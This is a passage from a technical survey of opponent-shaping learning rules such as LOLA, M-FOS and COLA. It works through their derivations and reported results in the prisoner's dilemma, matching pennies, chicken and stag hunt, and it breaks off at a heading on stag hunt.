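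The two scores differ by 1.63. Only rounds in which one player defected and the other cooperated contribute to this gap, by 3 each. Solving for the shares of the four outcomes shows that M-FOS defected while its opponent cooperated in 54% to 60% of rounds, weighted by the discount factor and averaged over the match. Both players cooperated in most of the remaining rounds.

Lu and colleagues plotted one match between M-FOS and a naive learner. M-FOS starts by playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner is sufficiently cooperative. It then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defecting, and the naive learner's policy oscillates in response.

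The simplified game from earlier sections, in which the naive learner cooperates with a fixed probability $q$, shows why switching gives a higher payoff. The payoffs below are for $q = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.96$. The extortion policy is from the worked example and has an 80% chance of cooperating in the first round.

| M-FOS plays | M-FOS earns | Naive learner earns | Slope of naive learner's payoff in $q$ |
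|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | −0.92 | −1.45 | +0.54 |
| Always defect | −0.20 | −2.90 | −1 |

Extortion makes cooperation worthwhile for the naive learner, so the learner's gradient raises $q$. Defection gives M-FOS a much higher payoff in the current episode but also lowers $q$. A best-replying opponent would defect at once in response, but the naive learner takes only one gradient step, so it still cooperates often in the next episode. M-FOS can therefore return to extortion before the learner's cooperation collapses.

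If M-FOS defects in more than about 38% of episodes, the naive learner's average falls below −2. In the simplified game, M-FOS can defect in only about 35% of episodes before the two slopes balance, which leaves the naive learner at −1.96. The actual learner adjusts five probabilities instead of one, and M-FOS can choose a new policy to suit each combination of them, which probably explains why the learner's average falls further. Lu and colleagues themselves attribute the low score to the learner's failure to find its best reply in a single step.

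"Extortion" describes only part of what M-FOS does. An extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense commits to one policy and shares the gains unequally. M-FOS also exploits how slowly its opponent learns, and the gains from that depend on the opponent's learning rule. With the genetic algorithm, M-FOS held the naive learner to −1.69, which an extortion strategy could have produced.

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) argue in *Meta-Value Learning* that M-FOS uses arbitrarily fast policy changes to derail naive and LOLA learners, so it learns to act on other learners rather than to learn alongside them. Their algorithm, MeVa, changes its policy gradually by following the gradient of its discounted returns over many future learning steps. They report that MeVa also learned extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so extortion doesn't require abrupt policy changes.

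### Why two extortioners end up cooperating

M-FOS exploits almost every opponent but earns −1.01 against itself, and the final policies in 32 plotted matches are mostly close to tit-for-tat. Extortion is a poor strategy between equals. If both players used the extortion strategy from the worked example, cooperation would die out, because each returns only 80% of the cooperation it receives. Starting from an 80% chance of cooperation, they would earn about −1.86 each at $\gamma = 0.96$, close to the payoff for mutual defection.

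But these policies are not equilibria of the learning process. The best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate more, so two extortioners that are still learning each have a reason to return cooperation more often. If both do, they end up returning it nearly every time, which is tit-for-tat.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, propose a general explanation of why shapers cooperate with each other. In their analysis of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents extort naive learners, but the extortion turns into cooperation when two learning-aware agents meet. They argue that this also explains why LOLA led to cooperation.

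*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) tested a similar sequence in stages. Its agents adapt to their partner within an episode, without changing their weights. A new agent that trained against a fixed agent of this kind learned to extort it. Two agents that started from such extortion policies and trained against each other then shaped each other into more cooperative behaviour.

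M-FOS's training schedule also moves from naive opponents to other M-FOS agents, so its self-play score of −1.01 is compatible with the explanation. But Lu and colleagues did not train M-FOS without the schedule in this tournament, so we can't tell from the score how much is due to mutual extortion and how much to a favourable starting point.

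## Results in matching pennies

The players cannot both gain in matching pennies, because their payoffs sum to 0 in every cell. The game can still test whether agents that learn together settle at the equilibrium, and how much a shaper can win from an opponent that is still learning. LOLA does well on the first test but badly on the second.

### Why naive learners circle

Let $p$ be the matching player's probability of heads and $q$ the other player's. Write $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$, which run from −1 (always tails) to +1 (always heads). The matching player's expected payoff is then $xy$ and the other player's is $-xy$. If both follow their own gradients in the probabilities with step size $\delta$, each update is

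$$x \leftarrow x + 4\delta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4\delta x.$$

If $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.5$, the matching player has no reason to move yet, but the other player gains by shifting towards tails. The matching player then shifts towards tails too, the other player moves back towards heads, and the cycle repeats. The squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, grows by a factor of $1+16\delta^2$ with every update. At $\delta = 0.1$ that is 16%, so the players spiral outwards and reach nearly deterministic play within about one cycle, or roughly 16 updates.

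### How looking ahead damps the circling

LOLA's shaping term multiplies two derivatives. The slope of the matching player's payoff in $q$ is $2(2p-1)$, and the mixed derivative of the other player's payoff is −4, so the term is

$$-8\eta\,(2p-1),$$

where $\eta$ is the look-ahead rate. It is negative when the player favours heads and positive when it favours tails, so it always pulls $p$ towards one half. At $p = 0.7$ it equals $-3.2\eta$, or −0.32 at a look-ahead rate of 0.1. If $q = 0.6$, the ordinary gradient is +0.4, and the two add up to 0.08. The LOLA learner still moves towards heads, but at a fifth of the naive learner's speed.

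The look-ahead return shows where the pull comes from. After the opponent's predicted step, the matching player expects

$$xy - 4\eta x^2.$$

The second part is what the player loses when the opponent adapts to its bias, and it is zero only at $p = 1/2$. Foerster and colleagues give a similar interpretation, in which LOLA agents anticipate that exploiting a deviation from equilibrium will make them easier to exploit after the opponent's next step.

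Differentiating the penalty gives $-16\eta(2p-1)$, twice the shaping term. The other half is the anticipation term, which the original LOLA drops. The two terms are equal in any zero-sum game because $V^2 = -V^1$. A LookAhead learner, which anticipates the opponent's step without trying to influence it, would therefore make the same update here as the original LOLA. Stability in matching pennies is evidence for looking ahead, but it can't distinguish shaping from anticipation.

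If both players use the original rule with $\delta = \eta = 0.1$, each update shrinks the squared distance from equilibrium to 87% of its previous value instead of increasing it to 116%.

### Stability in the repeated game

Foerster and colleagues tested this in the iterated game, again with 50 pairs of each kind. They lowered the discount factor to 0.9 because it made learning more stable.

| Pair | Gradients | Equilibrium play | Standard deviation of payoff per step |
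|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | exact | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| Two LOLA learners | exact | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Two naive learners | estimated | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| Two LOLA learners | estimated | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The average payoff is 0 in all four rows because the game is zero-sum, so the standard deviation is the informative number. The naive learners' standard deviation of 0.37 means that one is typically well ahead of the other when training stops, and the lead would probably change hands if training continued. The naive learners with exact gradients ended up playing heads or tails almost with certainty in each situation.

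The equilibrium percentages could be shares of all 500 learned probabilities (five situations, two agents, 50 runs), since 98.8% of 500 is 494. They are probably not shares of runs, since 98.8% of 50 is not a whole number. The gap between LOLA and naive learning is far too large to depend on which definition is used. The naive learners with estimated gradients may have a smaller spread only because they took small steps and stayed closer to their random starting policies.

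This stability earns LOLA little extra reward. In the round-robin tournament where it came first in the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA finished near the middle in matching pennies, with differences within the error bars. This is roughly what an equilibrium player should expect, because playing heads exactly half the time earns 0 on average against any opponent, so the policy can neither be exploited nor exploit others.

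### High look-ahead rates

The damping can also overshoot. In the calculation above, two players who set $\delta$ and $\eta$ to the same value move away from the equilibrium if that value exceeds 1/4, because each correction takes them past it to a point farther away on the other side.

Willi and colleagues looked for this effect in one-shot matching pennies, with one log-odds parameter per player. At a look-ahead rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge. COLA converged, and faster than it did at low rates.

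Their analysis of the game with payoffs $-xy$ and $xy$ explains the pattern. Near the equilibrium, matching pennies in log-odds behaves like that game with payoffs a quarter as large, so a rate of 10 here corresponds to 2.5 there. Putting the converted rates into their formulas gives the factor by which each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium:

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA (with anticipation term) | Consistent update |
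|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 139 | 0.04 |

At low rates, LOLA and the consistent update perform almost the same, with LOLA marginally faster. Above a rate of about 3.5, LOLA moves away from the equilibrium, while the consistent update continues to converge faster as the rate increases. These results apply only close to the equilibrium and assume that COLA's networks have learned the consistent update accurately.

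The consistency losses support that assumption. At a rate of 10, COLA's loss was 0.002, against 0.06 for LOLA and 6.56 for fourth-order LOLA, so higher orders of reasoning made the mismatch worse. At a rate of 1, fourth-order LOLA was more consistent than COLA, though both losses were negligible. Willi and colleagues also found that more consistent update rules tended to have less variable payoffs during training at the higher rate.

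COLA's practical advantage is narrower than the result at a rate of 10 suggests, because a designer who can choose the rate can give LOLA a smaller one. COLA is useful here mainly when the right rate is unknown.

### How M-FOS exploits learners

Lu and colleagues also ran their tournament on iterated matching pennies, with a learning rate of 0.1. These are M-FOS's winnings per step, and each opponent lost the same amount.

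| M-FOS against | Trained with PPO | Trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| LOLA | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| M-MAML | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| M-FOS | 0.0 | not run |

Earning 0.20 per step means winning about 60% of the rounds. The other algorithms hardly beat one another. LOLA earned 0.02 against a naive learner and 0.02 against M-MAML, and M-MAML earned 0.01 against a naive learner. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, PPO was the better training method against every opponent, so the main results for this game don't mix the two training methods. M-FOS's score of 0 in self-play carries little information, because two copies of any rule average 0 by symmetry, whether they play the equilibrium or cycle around it.

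In Lu and colleagues' plots, LOLA gradually approaches the equilibrium against a naive learner, after which both average a payoff of zero. M-FOS keeps steering the naive learner's policy through states that M-FOS can exploit, staying ahead of the learner's updates.

The one-shot game shows how this can work. Let the naive learner be the mismatching player, so that it moves from $y$ to $y - 4\delta x$ after each game. Squaring that update and averaging over $T$ games gives the shaper's average payoff:

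$$\frac{y_0^2 - y_T^2}{8\delta T} + 2\delta \cdot \text{average of } x^2.$$

The first part is a one-off gain from the learner's initial bias and fades as the match goes on. The second part lasts only if the shaper keeps playing a lopsided policy. Its maximum is $2\delta$ per game, when $x$ is always +1 or −1.

A shaper can reach that maximum by switching sides. Suppose $\delta = 0.1$ and the learner starts at $y = 0.2$, which means it plays heads 60% of the time. The shaper always plays heads and earns 0.2. The learner then moves 0.4 towards tails, to $y = -0.2$. The shaper anticipates this and always plays tails, earning 0.2 again, and the learner moves back to $y = 0.2$. The learner keeps losing because each step is a sensible reply to the shaper's previous action, but the shaper switches before the next game.

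M-FOS can anticipate these swings because its network takes both players' last policies as input. The 0.2 in this example matches the measured 0.20 only by coincidence, since the learners in the experiment play a repeated game and adjust the log-odds of five probabilities.

LOLA doesn't find this cycle because its look-ahead return pairs the opponent's updated policy with LOLA's own current one. A lopsided policy lowers that return, so LOLA moves away from it. M-FOS can plan to switch sides by the time the opponent has adapted. As $x$ goes to 0, LOLA loses the lasting part of the payoff and keeps only the one-off part, which is consistent with its average of 0.02.

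A shaper can also exploit LOLA, despite its stability. In the same one-shot game with $\eta = 0.1$, a side-switching shaper could win 0.22 per game from the original LOLA rule and 0.24 from the exact version that Lu and colleagues used, slightly more than from a naive learner. When LOLA leans towards heads, the shaper plays heads, which drives LOLA towards tails. The damping pushes LOLA the same way and widens the swing. The measured losses were about equal, at 0.19 for LOLA and 0.20 for the naive learner. Two LOLA learners stay at the equilibrium because neither pushes the other away from it.

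Since the maximum gain is proportional to $\delta$, smaller learning steps would reduce the exploitation in this simplified game but also slow learning.

### What Advantage Alignment would do

Duque and colleagues did not test Advantage Alignment on matching pennies, so what follows is a calculation from their formula. In a zero-sum game the two players' advantages are exact opposites, $A^2_t = -A^1_t$. Write $S_t$ for the discounted sum of player 1's past advantages. The modified advantage becomes

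$$A^*_t = A^1_t\,(1 - \beta\gamma S_t).$$

In matching pennies, the correction only changes how strongly player 1 learns from its own advantage, with no separate weight on player 2's interests. Player 1 learns less from its advantage after a good run and more after a bad one. Player 2's past advantages sum to $-S_t$, so the factor on its advantage is $1 + \beta\gamma S_t$.

Suppose both players mix evenly and player 1 wins the first round, which gives it an advantage of +1. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values from the prisoner's dilemma experiment, $S_t$ is 0.9 in the second round. Player 1 then learns at 76% of the normal strength and player 2 at 124%. After six straight wins, the multiplier on player 1's learning turns negative, and it starts learning to make losing moves. In a social dilemma, this would be generosity towards a partner after good outcomes, but in matching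 pennies it only gives payoff to the opponent.

The rule resembles WoLF, which also learns faster when losing, but $S_t$ measures luck within the current game, not whether the policy is doing better than equilibrium play, so the rule doesn't damp the circling. If neither player's policy depends on the past, the correction averages to zero and leaves ordinary policy-gradient learning. If the policies do, the correction speeds up one player's learning and slows the other's in each situation, which stretches the circles into ellipses without drawing them inwards.

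The claim that Advantage Alignment preserves equilibria holds in matching pennies but fails in stag hunt. At the even mixture, each of a player's moves has zero advantage when averaged over the opponent's moves, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it zero. An implementation might still converge to the equilibrium, because Duque and colleagues add a bonus for random play that pushes each player towards an even mixture, which is the equilibrium here.

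## Results in chicken

A driver in chicken gains by going straight only if the other driver swerves, so an agent that can influence what its opponent learns can gain by teaching it to swerve. LOLA does this well against naive learners but crashes against copies of itself. M-FOS beats every opponent except a LOLA learner that has already settled on going straight. The evidence on LOLA's crashes is conflicting: the M-FOS paper reports that LOLA learners crash, while the COLA paper reports that one version of LOLA crashes and another does not.

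### Why LOLA learns to go straight

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 swerve (the first section used the probability of going straight). The general formula for the shaping term in a symmetric 2×2 game then has $R=0$, $S=-1$, $T=1$ and $P=-100$, which gives

$$A = 101 - 100p, \qquad K = -100, \qquad \text{shaping term} = -100\,\eta\,(101-100p).$$

$A$ is always positive because a driver is better off if the other swerves. $K$ is negative because the more often player 1 swerves, the less reason player 2 has to do so. The shaping term is therefore negative for every $p$ and pushes LOLA towards going straight.

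The ordinary gradient is $99 - 100q$, where $q$ is the other driver's probability of swerving. If both drivers swerve half the time, this gradient is +49, which favours swerving, and the shaping term is $-5100\eta$. Their sum favours going straight once the look-ahead rate $\eta$ exceeds about 0.0096. With log-odds as the parameters, the shaping term at this point is 16 times smaller relative to the ordinary gradient, so the threshold rises to about 0.15.

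Lu and colleagues parameterized each policy by its log-odds of swerving and used a learning rate of 1. At even odds, the ordinary gradient is +12.25 and the shaping term is −79.7, so the original LOLA rule changes its log-odds by about −67. Its probability of swerving falls to about one in $10^{29}$. In the same update, an opposing naive learner's log-odds rise by 12.25, which makes it almost certain to swerve. From then on, LOLA earns 1 per game and the naive learner loses 1, as LOLA predicted.

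If both drivers use LOLA, each expects the other to take that naive step towards swerving. Both move by −67 and go straight, so each loses 100 per game. Each would now gain 99 by swerving, but the sigmoid is so flat at such extreme log-odds that the gradient almost vanishes. The same flatness keeps two naive learners swerving. Letcher and colleagues wrote that LOLA agents in the Tandem game try to "enforce compliance by accelerating forwards", which is almost literally what they do in chicken.

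### Scores from the M-FOS tournament

Lu and colleagues ran the same round-robin tournament as in the other two games, with 100 updates per match. The row player's score comes first.

| | M-FOS | Naive learner | LOLA | M-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | −0.01, −0.01 | 0.97, −1.03 | −0.94, 0.87 | 0.86, −1.08 |
| **Naive learner** | | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.97, 0.94 | −0.27, 0.27 |
| **LOLA** | | | −85.96, −85.96 | 0.40, −0.42 |
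| **M-MAML** | | | | −0.15, −0.15 |

The two payoffs sum to less than zero (−200) only in a crash, so we can tell how often the drivers crashed from the sum of their scores. Two LOLA learners crashed in about 86% of games. M-FOS playing a naive learner crashed in about 0.03%, so M-FOS won almost the full 1 per game.

These averages must leave out the game between the two random starting policies. Each driver loses 25 on average in that game, so including it would keep any average over 100 games below 0.75.

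Against naive learners, LOLA and M-FOS both achieve nearly the maximum one-sided gain. LOLA's one-step horizon hardly matters because one update is enough to decide the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a shaper has to keep steering its opponent for many updates, M-FOS did far better than LOLA.

M-FOS's average of −0.01 against itself shows that two trained M-FOS agents avoid crashing. It doesn't show how, because the average would be about 0 whether both swerved every time or one of them went straight in half of the matches.

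Lu and colleagues call LOLA's behaviour in this game extortionary. LOLA goes straight, and the other driver swerves to avoid a crash. This isn't extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, where the extortioner cooperates some of the time, which makes cooperating worthwhile for its opponent.

### Why the first policy decides the match

M-FOS loses to LOLA because LOLA's policy stops changing before M-FOS makes its first choice. By default, M-FOS starts each match with a random policy, like the other learners, and chooses its own policy only afterward. LOLA computes its first update against that random policy and moves almost all the way to going straight. M-FOS can then swerve and lose 1 per game or go straight and lose 100, and its score of −0.94 shows that it nearly always swerved.

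When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its starting policy, the result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. A simple plan reproduces both scores.

1. M-FOS goes straight with certainty in the first game. LOLA's random starting policy goes straight half the time on average, so M-FOS expects $0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 1 = -49.5$ and LOLA expects −50.5.
2. LOLA updates. Its shaping term contains the factor $[q(1-q)]^2$, which is zero against an opponent that is certain of its move, so only the ordinary gradient is left. It is +99 before the conversion to log-odds and about +25 after it, and LOLA becomes almost certain to swerve.
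3. M-FOS earns 1 in each of the remaining 99 games and LOLA loses 1.

M-FOS's average is $(-49.5+99)/100 = 0.495$ and LOLA's is $(-50.5-99)/100 = -1.495$. The agreement doesn't prove that M-FOS learned exactly this plan, but any other explanation would also have to produce an average of half a crash per match. M-FOS loses about 50 at the start and then earns 1 per game, so it comes out ahead only if the match lasts more than about 50 games.

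The order matters so much because a learner's best reply to an opponent that is certain to go straight is to swerve. Whichever learner first becomes certain to go straight wins, and if both do so at the same time, they crash. The prisoner's dilemma has no such race, since an opponent that is certain to defect gives a learner no reason to cooperate.

M-MAML's results show that choosing the first policy helps but isn't enough. M-MAML lost 0.42 per game to LOLA, while the default M-FOS lost 0.94, and Lu and colleagues credit M-MAML's trained starting policy with stopping LOLA from going straight immediately. But M-MAML can't condition its later policies on what LOLA has done, and M-FOS did much better when it also had a trained starting policy.

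### Taylor LOLA crashes and exact LOLA doesn't

Willi and colleagues ran chicken with the same payoffs. At high look-ahead rates, agents trained with Taylor LOLA or SOS crashed, while those trained with exact LOLA, higher-order LOLA, Competitive Gradient Descent or COLA swerved.

The first step from even odds shows why. The table below gives changes in log-odds, where positive numbers are steps towards swerving. The learning rate equals the look-ahead rate, as in the COLA experiments.

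| Rule | Rate 0.04 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | +0.49 | +6.1 | +12.3 |
| Original LOLA (no anticipation term) | +0.36 | −13.8 | −67 |
| Taylor LOLA with anticipation term | +0.24 | −32.9 | −144 |
| Exact LOLA | +0.25 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| Competitive Gradient Descent | +0.39 | +1.5 | +1.7 |

Willi and colleagues plotted two rates, 0.04 and 0.5. At 0.04, every rule moves towards swerving. At 0.5, both Taylor versions jump towards going straight, while exact LOLA moves only slightly in that direction.

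The Taylor versions go wrong because they extrapolate linearly too far. At a rate of 1, the opponent's predicted step is +12.25 in log-odds. Linear extrapolation from the sigmoid's slope at even odds would raise the opponent's probability of swerving from 0.5 to about 3.6, so the anticipation term greatly overestimates the gain from going straight. Exact LOLA puts the predicted log-odds through the sigmoid, which gives a probability just below 1, so going straight is worth only 1 more than swerving.

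The shaping term differs for a similar reason. Exact LOLA measures the opponent's responsiveness after the predicted step, where the sigmoid is flat and further pressure would have almost no effect. The Taylor versions measure it at the current policy, where the sigmoid is steepest.

SOS was designed to prevent this sort of overreach, but it still crashed. Hutter found the same problem in a different version of chicken and explains that SOS only keeps the update from turning against the LookAhead direction, which may not agree with the naive gradient. Starting from even odds in this game, the LookAhead step at a rate of 0.5 is −13, so SOS could remove the shaping term completely and still go straight.

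Competitive Gradient Descent also has no shaping term, but each player's update accounts for the other's correction as well as the other's gradient. When both players start with the same policy, the algorithm therefore always steps towards swerving, however high the learning rate.

Better mutual prediction doesn't explain which rules crash. At a rate of 0.5, Willi and colleagues measured these consistency losses:

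| Rule | Consistency loss at 0.5 | Outcome at high rates |
|---|---|---|
| COLA | 0.03 | swerve |
| SOS | 475 | crash |
| Competitive Gradient Descent | 2,330 | swerve |
| Fourth-order LOLA | 4,320 | swerve |

SOS is more consistent than two of the rules that swerve. Fourth-order LOLA learned to swerve reliably despite an erratic update field around even odds. COLA has by far the smallest loss, though its loss was higher at moderate rates, with 0.70 at a rate of 0.1 compared with 0.01 at a rate of 1.

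### Why the two papers disagree about LOLA

Lu and colleagues give LOLA's update in its exact form, but their LOLA learners crashed in 86% of games against each other. Willi and colleagues report that exact LOLA doesn't crash. The two experiments are very similar, and Timon Willi and Jakob Foerster co-wrote both papers, which appeared in the same year.

| | Lu and colleagues | Willi and colleagues |
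|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 0, ±1, −100 | the same |
| Form | one-shot (inferred) | one-shot (inferred) |
| Starting log-odds | random, standard deviation 1 | random, standard deviation 1 |
| Rate | 1 | 0.04 and 0.5 in the plots |
| LOLA's formula | exact | Taylor and exact, run separately |
| Reported result | average over 100 updates | payoffs during training |

The two papers use the same payoffs, starting policies and form of the game, as far as they describe them, so these can't explain the difference. The rate doesn't explain it either, because exact LOLA takes almost the same small first step at 0.5 and at 1, while Taylor LOLA jumps towards going straight at both rates.

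The tournament most likely ran a Taylor version of LOLA despite the printed formula. Lu and colleagues write that after one update against most random policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability. Starting from even odds, exact LOLA would go straight only 56% of the time after one update, while both Taylor versions would do so almost every time. With either Taylor version, both learners would go straight at once from roughly nine in ten pairs of random starting policies. Those pairs would then crash in every later game, giving a crash rate close to the measured 86%.

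The printed formula also contains a clear error, so it isn't a reliable guide to the code. It takes the gradient of the opponent's return with respect to LOLA's parameters, but a naive opponent updates using the gradient with respect to its own parameters.

The difference in reporting could explain a small part of the gap. In a hand calculation, two exact LOLA learners with a rate of 1 start from log-odds of 0.5 and 0. Each expects the other to swerve, so both drift slowly towards going straight. After 14 updates, both go straight about 95% of the time. By then the sigmoid is so flat that neither expects the other to yield in one step, and the ordinary gradient pushes both back towards swerving. The slightly less committed learner moves back faster, and after about 19 updates it gives way completely.

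In this example, a plot of the later payoffs would show no crashes, but the early crashes would bring the average over 100 updates to about −12 per learner, which is still far from −86. Exact learners could score near −86 if both started from the same policy, since they would mirror each other and neither would give way, but Lu and colleagues drew their starting policies at random.

The example also suggests that "swerve" in the COLA paper may include outcomes where only one driver swerves. The payoffs are then +1 and −1, which average 0, the same as when both swerve.

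LOLA's score of 0.94 against a naive learner doesn't distinguish between versions of LOLA. The naive learner swerves after one update whichever version it faces. Exact LOLA then drifts towards going straight over the following games, so it would also average about 0.94 if it started from even odds.

*Accompanying repository for COLA* has a notebook that runs COLA and other learning rules on a set of games, and Lu and colleagues link to their project code. Running the tournament's LOLA agent for one step from even odds would show which version it is, because the candidate versions differ by more than 60 in log-odds after that step. If the tournament used a Taylor version throughout, the LOLA scores in the other two games come from it too. This would matter little in matching pennies, since a side-switching shaper could win nearly the same amount against either version.

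### Chicken with milder crashes

Two further studies used smaller penalties for a crash and still found shapers fighting over who gives way.

Hutter gave each driver 30 if both swerved and −30 if both went straight. If only one went straight, that driver got 40 and the other got 0. The players were transparent: each could predict how the other would act against it and base its own move on the prediction. Two naive learners always ended with one driver going straight and the other swerving, for an average payoff of 20.

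With exact LOLA, shaping helped both players at some intermediate look-ahead rates, where mutual swerving became the most likely outcome. With exact SOS, the results never differed significantly from those of naive learning. The first-order versions of both rules behaved very differently at high rates because each learner expected its own defection to make the other cooperate. Hutter's result therefore agrees with Willi and colleagues' about which version of LOLA is dangerous, although Hutter's game had different payoffs and richer policies.

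Hutter also had exact LOLA learners with different look-ahead rates play each other, using an actual learning rate of 1. The figures are the row player's average payoffs in the final game.

| Look-ahead rate | against 1 | against 3 | against 10 | against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

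A higher look-ahead rate helps only up to a point. A learner with a rate of 3 beats one with a rate of 1, but learners with rates of 10 and 30 almost always give way to both. Against each of the four rates, a learner with a rate of 3 does best or within the margin of error of the best. But if two people both choose 3 for their agents, the agents average a reward of about 21, well below the 30 each would get if both swerved. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two agents with a rate of 3 earned nearly the full reward for cooperation.

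An SOS learner with a rate of 3 beat one with a rate of 1 by moving towards going straight regardless of its predictions. Game theorists compare this to a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. M-FOS needed the same kind of commitment against LOLA.

The other study is by Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, and a later revision of it includes matches against newer shaping algorithms. In their repeated chicken, a crash costs each player 4, a player who swerves alone loses 2, and the other then gains 1. In one set of matches, one side was LOQA, the predecessor of Advantage Alignment. The other was a learner based on Q-values, which are running estimates of how much each move is worth, with varying amounts of reasoning about its opponent:

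- A learner that ignored the opponent, or only predicted its moves from their past frequencies, gave way to LOQA and lost 2 per round.
- A learner that modelled its opponent as someone adapting to it expected LOQA to give way. LOQA never did, and both players kept crashing.
- A learner that weighed several models of its opponent against the evidence recognised that LOQA was committed to going straight. It gave way and lost 2, the best result available against such an opponent.

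Gallego and colleagues report the same pattern when POLA replaces LOQA. POLA's updates depend less on how a program encodes a policy, but that doesn't help when two agents each expect the other to swerve. The second learner in the list can beat an adaptive opponent that isn't a shaper, and Gallego and colleagues conclude that no fixed depth of reasoning is best against every opponent.

### What Advantage Alignment would do

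Duque and colleagues didn't test Advantage Alignment on chicken. In the one-shot game, its correction is zero, and starting from even odds it would normally move towards swerving. In the repeated game, the correction depends on what has happened so far.

Suppose both drivers start at even odds, which gives each an expected payoff of −25 per round. A crash in the first round is then 75 worse than expected. In the second round, player 1's decision to swerve has an advantage of +24.5 for itself and +25.5 for player 2. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values from the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the correction is

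$$0.27 \times 0.9 \times (-75) \times 25.5 \approx -465.$$

The total is about −440, so player 1 learns to go straight after a crash, which is the vengeful case. After any first round without a crash, the same formula gives a correction of about +150 or more, and player 1 learns to swerve.

Two such learners would therefore learn to answer a crash with another crash. Both drivers also learn to swerve in the first round, where the correction is zero because there is no past, so crashes should become rare in training. But a single random crash could then start a long series of them, much as one accidental defection does between two players of strict tit-for-tat.

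## Stag hunt: what look-ahead predicts and what has been tested

In stag hunt, a shaper can't profit at its partner's expense, because the only payoff higher than the 3 a player always gets for hunting hare is the 4 each player gets when both hunt stag.

### The better equilibrium and the safer one

Stag hunt has two pure equilibria. Joint stag is payoff-dominant because it gives both players a higher payoff. Joint hare is risk-dominant, meaning it is the safer choice: a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from stag and is certain of 3 from hare.

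Naive learners settle on hare, the safer choice, unless both start with a probability of hunting stag above 0.75. Two that start at 0.6 and use a step size of 0.05 are both hunting hare after nine updates.

### How LOLA lowers the threshold

Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of hunting stag. The LOLA learner's payoff, $3-3p+4pq$, has slope $4p$ in $q$, and the mixed derivative of the other player's payoff is 4. The shaping term is their product times the look-ahead rate:

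$$\eta \cdot 4p \cdot 4 = 16\,\eta p.$$

It is never negative, so it always pushes towards stag. Adding the ordinary gradient gives $4q - 3 + 16\eta p$. Two LOLA learners with equal probabilities therefore move towards stag when

$$p > \frac{3}{4+16\eta}.$$

This is the original rule of Foerster and colleagues, which leaves out the anticipation term. With that term included, the threshold becomes $(3+12\eta)/(4+32\eta)$.

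| Look-ahead rate | Threshold, original LOLA | Threshold with anticipation term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive learning) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The anticipation term raises the threshold because a player below 0.75 predicts that its partner will move towards hare, which makes stag look worse. The threshold with this term stays above 0.375, no matter how high the look-ahead rate is.

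The shaping term shrinks with $p$ and vanishes at $p=0$, since a player who always hunts hare gets the same payoff whatever its partner does. LOLA can therefore move an undecided pair towards stag, but not a pair that has settled on hare. The effect is much weaker if the parameters are log-odds instead of probabilities. Starting from even odds, the original rule then needs a look-ahead rate above 2 to move towards stag.

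### A LOLA learner with a naive partner

Suppose a LOLA learner with a look-ahead rate of 0.25 plays a naive learner. Both start at 0.6 and use a step size of 0.05. These figures and the thresholds above are calculated, not taken from reported experiments.

| Updates | LOLA's probability of stag | Naive learner's probability of stag | LOLA's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
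| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 2.50 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 2.39 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 2.33 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

LOLA's payoff falls from 2.64 to 2.39 in two updates. By then LOLA hunts stag more than three-quarters of the time, so the naive learner turns towards stag too. LOLA's payoff falls further, to 2.33, before the learner's shift makes up for what LOLA loses by hunting alone. LOLA recovers its losses after 13 updates, compared with a player who takes the certain 3 from the start. The naive learner earns more than LOLA at every stage in between, and both end with 1 more than if both had hunted hare.

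With the other settings unchanged, if both players start with the same probability of playing stag, one LOLA learner and one naive learner reach stag when that probability is above about 0.46. The threshold is 0.375 for two LOLA learners and 0.75 for two naive learners.

Different step sizes could reverse the result:

- If the naive learner's step size were above 0.6, twelve times LOLA's, it would reach hare before LOLA had become a reliable enough partner. LOLA would then give up as well.
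- If LOLA's look-ahead rate were 0.05, matching the step its partner actually takes, the shaping term would be too weak at the start. Both players would drift to hare. LOLA succeeds in the table because it assumes that its partner learns five times as fast as it does.

### What M-FOS and Advantage Alignment should do

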